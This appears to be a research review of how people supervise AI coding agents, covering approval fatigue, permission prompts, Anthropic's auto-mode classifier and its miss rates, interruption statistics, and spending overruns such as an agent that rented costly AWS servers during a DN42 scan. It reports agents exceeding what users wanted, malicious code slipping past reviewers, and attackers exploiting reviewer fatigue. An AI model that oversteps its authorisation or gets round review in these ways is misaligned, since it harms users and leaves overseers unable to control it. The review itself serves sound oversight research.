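When the software sends a reviewer more actions to approve, fewer dangerous ones run without review, but a reviewer who gets too many is too tired to catch the dangerous ones. Safety is therefore highest when the software sends only some actions for review, and the best share depends on how many the reviewer can handle.

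An attacker could use the same effect to hide a malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when the software sent 88% of harmless actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, the success rate stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions, because the resulting 26 or so review requests were just over the reviewer's capacity.

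But Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to any data on people. The curve also starts with a reviewer who makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early on. Turan also tested how far reviewers agree about which actions are risky, but the reviewers were three personas played by a language model. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Turan's fatigue model gives a reason to avoid needless requests, but the 64% is not a target for a real team.

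Under this model, the timing of budget requests matters as well as their number. The developer is fresh when the agent asks for $40 before it starts, but their reliability has fallen to 0.3 if it asks for another $20 after 59 permission prompts.

### Prompts that hide the effect

People can also approve something harmful because the prompt doesn't tell them what will happen. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports, mostly from software developers' forums, of agents damaging or leaking files or being able to do so. They judged that user review contributed to the problem in 105 cases. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. (Some reports had both causes.)

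For example, a prompt might ask to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the file. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to always allow requests. The reports support this explanation in individual cases, but they can't show how often it happens, because people rarely publish a report when a prompt works and they click no.

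The researchers built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. The user sees which files changed instead of guessing what a command will change. This reduces the need for approval in advance, because the user can discard unwanted changes. It wouldn't work as well for spending, because the user can restore a deleted file but can't recover the tokens the agent used to delete it.

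*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested whether better information improves decisions. Each of 80 volunteers reviewed 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent's request to send the auditor a file looked harmless, but the agent had earlier copied the full invoice data into that file.

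Four groups of 20 people saw different amounts of information:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
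| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it around the consequence could be due to chance, since the groups were small. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a user would normally see, so the volunteers had more reason to look closely.

The best prompt took about 17 seconds longer to answer than the shortest one. Over 100 permission prompts, that would add almost half an hour. For one budget request, 17 seconds is a short delay, so it is reasonable for an agent that asks only once to explain what it will do, what the money will buy and which of the user's instructions apply.

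### A classifier in place of the prompt

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier decides what the agent can do without asking:

1. The software allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, along with actions that the user's own narrow rules permit.
2. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review them later.
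3. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. A quick check gives a yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier reasons about it more carefully and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to classify a dangerous action as safe, or tool results, which could contain an attacker's instructions.

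The second check reduces unnecessary blocks. In 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%. But the second check also allows some dangerous actions that the first one caught.

How often the classifier misses a dangerous action depends on the test:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases where an agent exceeded what the user wanted | 17% |
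| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks from Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the classifier | 7% |
| The 1,053 commands in the tester study | 11% |

The 52 real cases most closely resemble the mistakes an agent makes when trying to help, although they are few and come from an earlier version of the classifier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not give permission to erase its history. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to the classifier could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

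Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running in a mode where it can't ask anyone, Claude Code ends the run instead. Either way, the overnight migration would stop.

The classifier also doesn't control spending. Anthropic's default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The stuck migration agent does none of these, so the classifier could let it keep spending all night.

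*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar classifier at Cursor. Unlike Anthropic's, it can open files in the project to see what a command would run. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but the agent often finds another way, so users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. These are Cursor's own figures, and they measure how often people have to respond, not how many dangerous actions get through.

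### A comparison from real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

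This avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but percentages of flagged sessions can't show which mode is safer overall, because the safety systems may flag one mode more often than the other. If they flagged one in 100 manual sessions and three in 100 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. If they flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would be much safer.

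Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits or given their agents different work. Anthropic was again assessing its own product, with a model as the judge. The result is consistent with the tester study, but it doesn't show how much harm the classifier prevents.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that people examine plans more closely than prompts. If so, approving a budget once per task might work better than approving each paid step. Requests would be rare and come before the agent had done much work, and the developer could consider the job as a whole.

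But people may reject plans to refine them. A developer who likes most of a plan might still send it back to add a test or rule out an approach. The survey by Wu and colleagues makes this plausible. The most common reason developers gave for stepping in during a task was that the agent had misunderstood it or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while only 34% said they step in because of a risky or destructive command. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, since a simple no could mean either.

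A person who sends back a plan with a correction has probably read at least part of it, so the 39% is still some evidence that people pay attention. It doesn't show that they reject the right plans, because no one planted bad plans to test this. Plans may also need changes more often than commands do. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands had something wrong with them, people who reviewed both equally well could produce these rates.

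A price alone also gives the developer less to examine than a plan does. They might notice that a plan for the migration leaves out the database tests, but they couldn't tell that from a $40 budget. They might therefore approve a bare budget request as quickly as a permission prompt, even if the request appears only once. Showing the price beside the plan, with the median cost of similar jobs, would give them something to check.

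Approving a plan can also make people less watchful later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If the developer assumes the $40 will pay for the steps in the plan, they may not notice the agent spending half of it on something else.

### When the request is for money

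All of these findings concern permission prompts or reviews of code and plans, not requests to approve a budget. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the closest evidence on spending. It had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The agent tried to buy two things nobody had asked for, travel insurance for $12 and an airport lounge pass for $25.

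One group approved or refused every action. In a second, a model allowed routine actions and sent the rest to the person. People in the third group set their own rules in advance, choosing for each kind of action whether the agent could go ahead, had to ask first, or could never do it. The table shows how many people approved each purchase when the agent asked:

| | Approved every action themselves | A model handled routine actions | Set their own rules |
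|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

Of the 35 people who set rules, 31 chose "ask me first" for spending, which put off the decision. These 31 then approved the unrequested purchases more often than people who had to answer every prompt. Approval fatigue alone doesn't easily explain this, because they saw fewer prompts, about 11 on average instead of 18. But the last column includes only people who had chosen to be asked, and Yan's data can't show why they said yes more often. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone.

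Approving a purchase outside the original task isn't always a mistake. Someone who didn't ask for travel insurance may still decide it is worth $12, especially when the money is simulated. Yan's study shows that asking for approval first often fails to keep an agent within its original task, but it doesn't show that people approved purchases they would regret.

People seem to want the chance to decide, though that doesn't mean they review requests carefully. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), 15 people played shoppers and said how far an agent could go without checking with them. Even when the product suited the shopper, was returnable and had a normal price, participants answered 33 times out of 63 that the agent should confirm first, and another four times that it should not buy. Answers varied by person and by kind of purchase. Participants would let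 the agent book hotels automatically about twice as often as they would let it buy clothes.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers who said they step in over excessive time or spending wanted the agent to check in when its time or token use exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the other developers. A request at that point would at least come with a record of what the agent had done and spent, which the developer could compare with the original estimate.

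None of these studies tested whether people notice an unreasonable estimate for a whole task. A researcher could adapt Anthropic's method by replacing one ordinary $40 estimate with $400 for the same work, then recording how many people approve it.

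## How do people supervise agents that run until stopped?

If people approve requests without reading them carefully, it may be better to let the agent work and have someone step in when it goes wrong. That only helps if the person notices the problem in time. Most of the evidence comes from usage logs, which show when people stopped an agent but not whether they should have stopped it sooner.

### From approving steps to stepping in

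Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study and uses two sources. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public interface, which thousands of customers use to run their own agents. Anthropic can't link these calls into sessions, so it had to assess each one in isolation. The second source is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, though people use that product overwhelmingly for programming.

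In this study, a "turn" lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. Anthropic's documentation uses the same word for a single round trip. The median turn in Claude Code took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from the holidays with more narrowly defined work.

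Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when it needs redirecting. On this view, a person can oversee an agent well without checking each action, as long as they can intervene when needed.

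The study covers a period when Claude Code asked for approval by default. Auto mode became the default in August 2026, so a new user may rely on intervening from the first day, before learning what usually goes wrong.

### What a higher interruption rate can't show

The two trends don't prove that the same people approve less and watch more. Anthropic reports averages for users with similar experience and doesn't say whether interruptions are more common in sessions with automatic approval. The extra interruptions could come mostly from users who still approve each action.

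The interruption rate is also measured per turn, not per minute. If experienced users gave the agent jobs that took 1.8 times as long, and interrupted as often per minute as new users, their rate would rise from 5% to about 9% even if they watched no more closely. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The data on experience cover only people who joined after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out averaged about five a day.

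Fewer interventions can be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The reasons for stopping say more than the rate does. Anthropic had Claude classify samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, and listed the most common reasons:

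| Why users interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
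| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Some of these interruptions happen because the user has enough help or wants to run the next test personally, not because the agent made a mistake.

The 17% of interruptions made because an agent was slow or excessive are the closest match to the stuck migration agent. If that share also holds for experienced users, they stop an agent for this reason in about 1.5% of turns. But Anthropic doesn't report how long those agents had been wasting money before someone stopped them, so an interruption after two minutes counts the same as one after two hours.

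### Most corrections come after the turn

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, provide an independent check. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and compared the Claude Code sessions with Anthropic's results:

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
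| Median turn | about 45 seconds | about 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile | over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupt | 5% to 9%, depending on experience | 4.5% |
| Which is more common? | The agent's questions | Users' interruptions |

Users were about ten times as likely to object after a turn as to interrupt during it. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. This figure is approximate because a small language model sorted the prompts, and its labels for whether a prompt was an objection matched those of human judges only 79% of the time.

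A principal who waits until the end of a turn to object loses little if the turn lasts 20 seconds, but if it lasts all night, they have already paid for the whole run.

Some users also interrupt the agent at what is effectively an approval gate. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last tool call was the one that ends its planning phase, although such calls make up only 0.1% of all tool calls. These users stopped the agent before it changed any code, when redirecting it takes the least work.

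The logs probably leave out some of the worst sessions, because a developer who abandons the agent's work entirely never publishes the record. About 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging software.

### When the agent asks

An agent can also involve the principal again by asking a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often on complex tasks, but that increase was smaller.

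This suggests the agent has some sense of when it is unsure. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that features such as planning mode may affect the figures.

Baumann and colleagues found far fewer questions, in about 3% of turns. The two studies may have counted questions differently. Claude Code has a tool for asking questions, and a count based on that tool would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply. It isn't clear whether agents or users start more of the stops, and it won't be until someone applies one definition to both sets of logs.

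Developers seem to want agents to check with them sometimes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous. In a smaller survey in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones, while two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

But each question takes up the principal's time. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a job much like the library migration, in which agents converted six programs from one programming language to another. The agents raised 125 questions and problems. A separate agent that stood in for the user settled 96, and the other 29 went to a person, who spent about five minutes on each, or almost two and a half hours in total. At the same rate, the person would have needed more than ten hours to handle all 125.

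To judge well when to ask a person a question, an agent would have to compare the value of the answer with the burden of the interruption. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) reviewed public information on five widely used coding agents and found none that documented a meaningful measure of that burden.

Questions also can't replace watching, because an agent asks only if it recognises a problem, and the stuck migration agent never did.

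### What watching demands

The principal can interrupt usefully only if they are present, see the right information and understand it before the agent has gone much further. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Most found that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least half of the listed supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

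People who supervise agents have a lot to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each prompt led on average to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that much takes about ten minutes at a normal speed of 238 words a minute. For users with expert knowledge of the task, the output was typically about 3,200 words per prompt.

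Agents also write faster than people read, so a person who tried to read everything would fall further and further behind. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens a second for coding agents, compared with about five for an adult reader.

People supervise these agents by looking for particular things. Participants who tested a tool for following an agent's steps, described in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), did not monitor the whole record. They usually started from the conversation, found the relevant part of the task and then looked at the details. This saves time, but it works best when the person already has a question. A developer who doesn't suspect that a test service is down has no reason to check.

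Long stretches without trouble make supervision harder. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into older kinds of automation, where operators who rarely had to act lost track of what the system was doing and were badly prepared when they had to step in. After an agent has worked well for three hours, its supervisor may be less able to understand a problem that comes up in the fourth.

People who watch an agent closely can also miss problems. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice that their coding agent had inserted malicious code. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the code. Deliberate sabotage is harder to spot than an agent repeating itself, so these figures probably overstate how often people would miss ordinary waste.

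### One person, many agents

Supervision gets harder when one person runs several agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed one week of OpenAI Codex use in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once. Only 10.7% of OpenAI's employees kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point.

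Other OpenAI figures suggest that running agents in parallel is more common. According to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), the company said that more than 60% of users ran several tasks at once at some point during the day. But people active on a given day are probably heavier users than those active at any time in a week, and the two counts may use different definitions of a task. Johnston and colleagues counted only work in separate conversations that overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

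The 1% of OpenAI's employees who used agents most each ran at least about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. Someone who spent eight hours a day only supervising that work could give each hour of it less than seven minutes of attention.

Suppose a person checks *k* agents in rotation and spends *m* minutes on each. If an agent gets stuck at a random moment, it waits *km*/2 minutes on average before the person looks at it again. If each agent gets stuck λ times an hour and then spends *r* dollars a minute, the expected waste per hour is

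waste = λ · *r* · *m* · *k*²/2

The waste grows with the square of the number of agents because more agents get stuck and each stuck agent runs longer before someone checks it. If each check takes two minutes, each agent has one fault every ten hours, and each agent costs 29 cents a minute like the migration agent, then three agents waste about 26 cents an hour and 20 waste about $11.60. This assumes that a two-minute check is enough to spot the fault and that fixing it takes no time.

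Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents, most often three. The developers were especially likely to miss errors and requests for clarification, and sometimes found an agent still waiting for an answer. One described this as "wasting my agent's time".

The researchers then built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and highlights those that need attention. In a test with 16 developers, it raised the rate of completed tasks by 63%, and participants supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents, and they still had to understand what an agent had done after the dashboard directed them to it.

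### When nobody is watching

The usage studies provide the least information about agents that run without anyone present. Anthropic's figures on interruptions cover only interactive sessions, and its June follow-up also left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. A low interruption rate in a scheduled overnight job would mean little anyway, because nobody is there to interrupt.

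Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished code changes in the morning. Reviewers can keep bad code out of the product, but they can't recover what the agent spent producing it.

Asking people questions doesn't work well overnight either. Each of the six translated programs needed between one and eleven human answers. If the migration agent needed an answer at nine in the evening, it would have to guess or wait eleven hours.

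A phone can make the developer easier to reach. Claude Code lets a user start a session on one machine and continue it on a phone, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026). But the software still has to detect something worth waking the developer for, and the developer has to wake up. If the test service fails at two in the morning and the agent has $20 of its $40 left, an alert can save at most $20 in tokens. The alert may be worth more if the developer can restart the service and have the migration finished by eight.

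## What do recorded overruns show?

The stuck migration agent is a made-up example, but developers have reported many real overruns. *Token Budgets*, in which Khan also measured the amount that software reserves for each request, has the largest collection of them. The collection covers 2023 to April 2026 and includes 63 confirmed incidents from 21 projects that make software for running agents.

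### How Khan collected the incidents

Khan looked at projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Each project had at least 1,000 stars, which work like bookmarks, and offered some kind of budget setting or had a report about overspending. Khan searched their public fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates.

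| Type of report | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed incidents | 63 |
| Missing features that a project's maintainers acknowledged | 28 |
| Users' requests for a budget feature | 14 |
| Borderline cases | 5 |

A second person then independently labelled each report as a fixed fault, an unfixed fault, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. Agreement between the two raters was strong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837, where 1 is full agreement. However, the labels don't correspond to the four types in the table, so this doesn't directly confirm the count of 63. The raters had most trouble telling faults from feature requests, because a user who asks whether a cost can be controlled may be describing either.

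The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independent projects, but not how common they are, because Khan chose projects partly for signs of overspending and nobody knows how many runs went well. The catalogue also leaves out closed products such as Cursor and any overrun that the user paid for without reporting. Khan recorded 18 cases from 2023, 25 from 2024 and 52 from 2025, but the number of people using agents also grew in those years.

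To check the effect of this selection, Khan chose another 20 projects by popularity alone and found relevant reports in 12 of them. That 60% is a share of projects, not runs, so a project with a million successful runs and one reported overrun would count the same as one that overspends every day. A single person classified these reports and had read the full discussion for only about 25 of the 63 that seemed relevant.

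### What went wrong

Khan grouped all 110 reports by their main cause:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that users could not see | 22 |
| Conversation history that kept growing | 13 |
| Storage that multiplied costs | 13 |
| No spending limit available | 12 |
| Several agents drawing on one budget | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

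The raters agreed much less about causes, with a kappa of 0.44. They reliably recognised hidden costs (0.78), but many of the other categories overlap. For example, a retry loop also makes the history grow, and can run longer if there is no limit. Another rater might well have ranked a different cause first.

One loop occurred in Anthropic's Claude Code. A user reported spending $235 in four days because of a fault in compaction, the summarising of old history. There were at least ten similar reports between August and December 2025. Approving an estimate would hardly have helped, since no estimate would have allowed for an unknown fault. At the average cost of $2.45 an hour, a $40 cap would have stopped the spending after about 16 hours. A person might have taken much longer to notice it because the hourly cost was so low.

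Some users had a limit that didn't directly cap spending. In a case involving LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, the limit applied to the number of steps, which can differ greatly in cost. Khan reproduced the problem with a two-cent cap and 30 trials for each of several tools. LangGraph and two other toolkits that limited steps or turns exceeded the cap in every trial. In a similar test with a cap of about half a cent, the overshoot reached 1,395% of the cap.

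Two tools that tracked spending in dollars also exceeded the two-cent cap in every trial, because they checked the total only after each reply and so allowed one extra request. Overspending by one request is a much smaller fault than having no dollar limit, although the two look equally bad in a count of failed trials. Khan's own software, which reserves the cost before each request, never exceeded the cap.

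Even a dollar limit depends on accurate records. Users of Pydantic AI, another toolkit, filed four reports about missing usage figures from model providers. A cap wouldn't count the unrecorded spending, as in Khan's simulation of under-reported costs, and a person watching the same figures wouldn't notice it either.

A single request can also be very large. In the toolkit Mastra, a component that monitors an agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in one call. At a hypothetical price of $6 per million input tokens, a call of that size would cost $12. Someone watching only the agent might see nothing unusual. A cap checked between requests would stop only the next call, while a reservation could have blocked the first.

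Projects often fixed these faults quickly once somebody reported them. Claude Code released a fix in two days, and several other projects did so within a day. But one report about growing history stayed open for more than 13 months. Khan found no case in which a project prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it, but a catalogue of overruns would rarely include one that never happened.

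### When agents share a budget

Eleven reports involved agents that handed work to other agents. In Khan's experiment with three agents sharing one balance, the version without a lock exceeded the budget in all 30 trials. Two versions that used a lock, written in Python and Rust, and two that divided the money beforehand never exceeded it.

The faulty version could easily pass a developer's tests with a generous budget, because the fault appears only when the budget is less than the combined cost of the agents' calls. In Khan's tests, the calls cost 0.069 cents in total, and the agents exceeded budgets of 0.05 and 0.06 cents but not 0.069 or 0.1 cents.

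Khan's software prevents this mistake with Rust's ownership rules. Once a program has handed a budget to one agent, it can't use or copy that budget elsewhere. Khan wrote the faulty design in Rust in three ways, and none of them compiled. The rules protect a developer who forgets the lock, but they don't limit spending any better than a correctly locked counter.

When an agent worked alone, a four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates as Khan's software also kept it within the cap in all 30 trials. The developer of the library migration could therefore add a basic token cap with very little code, as long as the agent doesn't hand work to other agents.

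Approving the budget in advance would not have fixed the shared counter, because the principal may have approved the right amount. Watching the run would not have helped much either, because the three calls ran at almost the same time.

### The network scan that cost $6,531

The most detailed case outside Khan's catalogue involved rented servers. In May 2026, someone asked an agent to join and index DN42, a hobbyist network where people practise the techniques that connect large networks on the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a DN42 participant's account of what followed.

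According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the operator had given the agent full access to an account at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers by the hour. The agent planned to use five servers with 48 processors each, along with other services, to scan at 20 gigabits a second. It then applied its setup file several times, creating another copy of the whole system each time. DN42 participants estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

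The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Lan Tian also describes attempts to waste the agent's outgoing AWS traffic, so the agent's choices may not account for the whole charge.

The agent did have two limits. On May 9, it told DN42's administrators that it could not write code in their records without its user's permission, and asked them to do it instead. They told it to ask its owner. The operator had therefore required approval for a change that cost nothing, while the agent could rent servers without asking. The agent's AWS key was also due to expire the following week, which limited how long it could keep spending. If the spending had continued at the same rate for seven days, it would have reached about $46,000.

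Several other controls could have reduced the loss:

- **Approval before each rental.** A request for five 48-processor servers, with their price, might have made the operator stop. Approval would have to cover every rental, because the agent kept creating copies. But the operator might have said yes. After the bill arrived, their conclusion was that "next time a better agent is needed".
- **A rule against large servers.** AWS can refuse to start expensive types of server in an account, which would have blocked the agent's first order. The rule would need a limit on the number of servers too, or the agent could rent many small ones.
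- **An alert when a server starts.** AWS records a new server within minutes. At an average of $272 an hour, an operator who responded within half an hour would have lost about $136.
- **A budget in AWS.** This would probably have come too late. AWS billing data can be up to 24 hours old, and its budget controls use that data.

A cap on the agent's tokens would not have counted the servers at all, as with the rented test server in the migration.

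The delay in AWS's billing data affects other kinds of loss. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that usually paid $10 to $15 a month but received a $14,000 charge for a single day, after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude models.

AWS has since added budgets for AI spending and a cost estimate for each agent, both announced in late 2026, according to Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill*. The estimates would show which agent incurred a charge, but they would have helped the DN42 operator only if they updated much faster than the bill.

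### How fast the money goes

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an even faster loss at an unnamed financial company. An accounting agent tried repeatedly to repair a damaged record and failed, making more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour. The source is weaker because the account is third-hand. Churchill cites a news site's coverage of a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A $50,000 bill for that many calls works out to about $3.33 per call, roughly 20 times the cost of the hundredth request in the worked bill.

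The table shows what a 30-minute delay, the average for someone who checks once an hour, would cost if each agent spent at a constant rate:

| Case | Loss | Duration | Cost per hour | Cost of a 30-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's compaction fault | $235 | 4 days | $2.45 | $1.22 |
| DN42 scan | $6,531 | about 1 day | $272 | $136 |
| Accounting agent | about $50,000 | under 1 hour | over $50,000 | over $25,000 |

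Hourly checks would have limited the first two losses if the person checking had recognised the problem. The Claude Code fault would have been harder to recognise, because $2.45 an hour could easily look like normal use. With the accounting agent, the loss would have exceeded $1,600 even if someone had responded within two minutes, so only an automatic limit could have kept it small.

An agent can also waste money while it waits for something else to finish. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* describes this in the goal mode of OpenAI's Codex. The software started a new turn 0.03 seconds after the last one ended, and the agent kept checking whether the other job was done. Each check sent the model hundreds of thousands of tokens of history. Codex has a rule against continuing after a turn with no tool call, but it would not stop this because each check is a tool call.

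In the consultancy's archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode accounted for half of all input tokens. On average, each used about 72 times as many as an ordinary session. Some of that difference is expected because people use goal mode for long jobs, and much of the repeated input may have qualified for the cache discount. A cap would limit this kind of waste but might also end a useful job that only needed to wait for another to finish. It would be better for the software to pause the agent and wake it when the other job is done.

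### A company's yearly budget

A company can overspend without any single run going wrong. Uber gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025 and used up its entire 2026 AI budget in about four months. According to Huxiu's *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026), 95% of Uber's engineers used AI coding tools each month, compared with 20% to 40% for typical business software. Each engineer's use cost between $500 and $2,000 a month.

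Huxiu estimates Uber's total at $24 million, assuming that 6,000 engineers each spent $1,000 a month for four months. Uber has not published the actual figure.

Uber had encouraged this use, even ranking employees on leaderboards, before it introduced a cap. Each employee can now spend up to $1,500 a month on each coding tool and can't move unused money from one tool to another, according to *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (江瀚视野, 2026), a Chinese column that cites Bloomberg. Employees can see their spending on a dashboard and ask for an exception if they need more.

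This cap limits the heaviest users more than it limits Uber's total spending. If 6,000 engineers each spent the full $1,500 on one tool, the monthly bill would be $9 million, 50% more than Huxiu's estimate of $6 million. Employees who use several tools could spend even more. A company that wants to stay within a yearly budget would also need to limit total spending and decide whose work stops when the money runs out.

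*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Meta and AT&T were also capping employees' AI use, and Amazon had dropped its usage leaderboard. In August, Uber's technology chief said that the period of maximising AI spending was ending, according to *Uber's tech chief says the AI 'tokenmaxxing' era is ending* (Stanciuc, 2026).

According to Uber's own figures, reported by Mills (2026) in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, the company's total AI spending had been stable since April, although weekly agent requests were 9.4 times as high as in February. The figures also show that, with the same model, the cost per 1,000 requests had fallen by nearly 34% from its April peak.

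Uber made several changes that affect the cost of a run:

- It sends smaller tasks to cheaper models.
- It limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, even with models that can handle a million.
- It shows engineers the running cost of a session while they work.
- It keeps cached text for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often leave a session idle for longer than that.

The session limit appears to restrict the length of the conversation, not the total number of tokens billed. At the invented price for cached input, reading the history costs 24 cents for a request with 400,000 tokens of it and 60 cents for one with a million, but an agent could still make any number of requests under the limit.

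Because Uber made these changes together, its results can't show how much the personal cap saved. Reports of the cap appeared in June, but spending had been stable since April, so the cap is unlikely to be the main explanation. Uber also began using open models, which are often cheaper.

Approving each run would probably not have kept Uber within its budget, because an engineer who approves a $5 task sees only that the task is worth $5, not that thousands of colleagues are making the same decision. The approvals themselves would take each engineer little time. Uber's engineers now start more than 30,000 agent tasks a day. If each approval took 16 seconds, about as long as volunteers took to answer the shortest prompts in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the total would be about 133 hours a day, or less than a minute and a half for each of 6,000 engineers.

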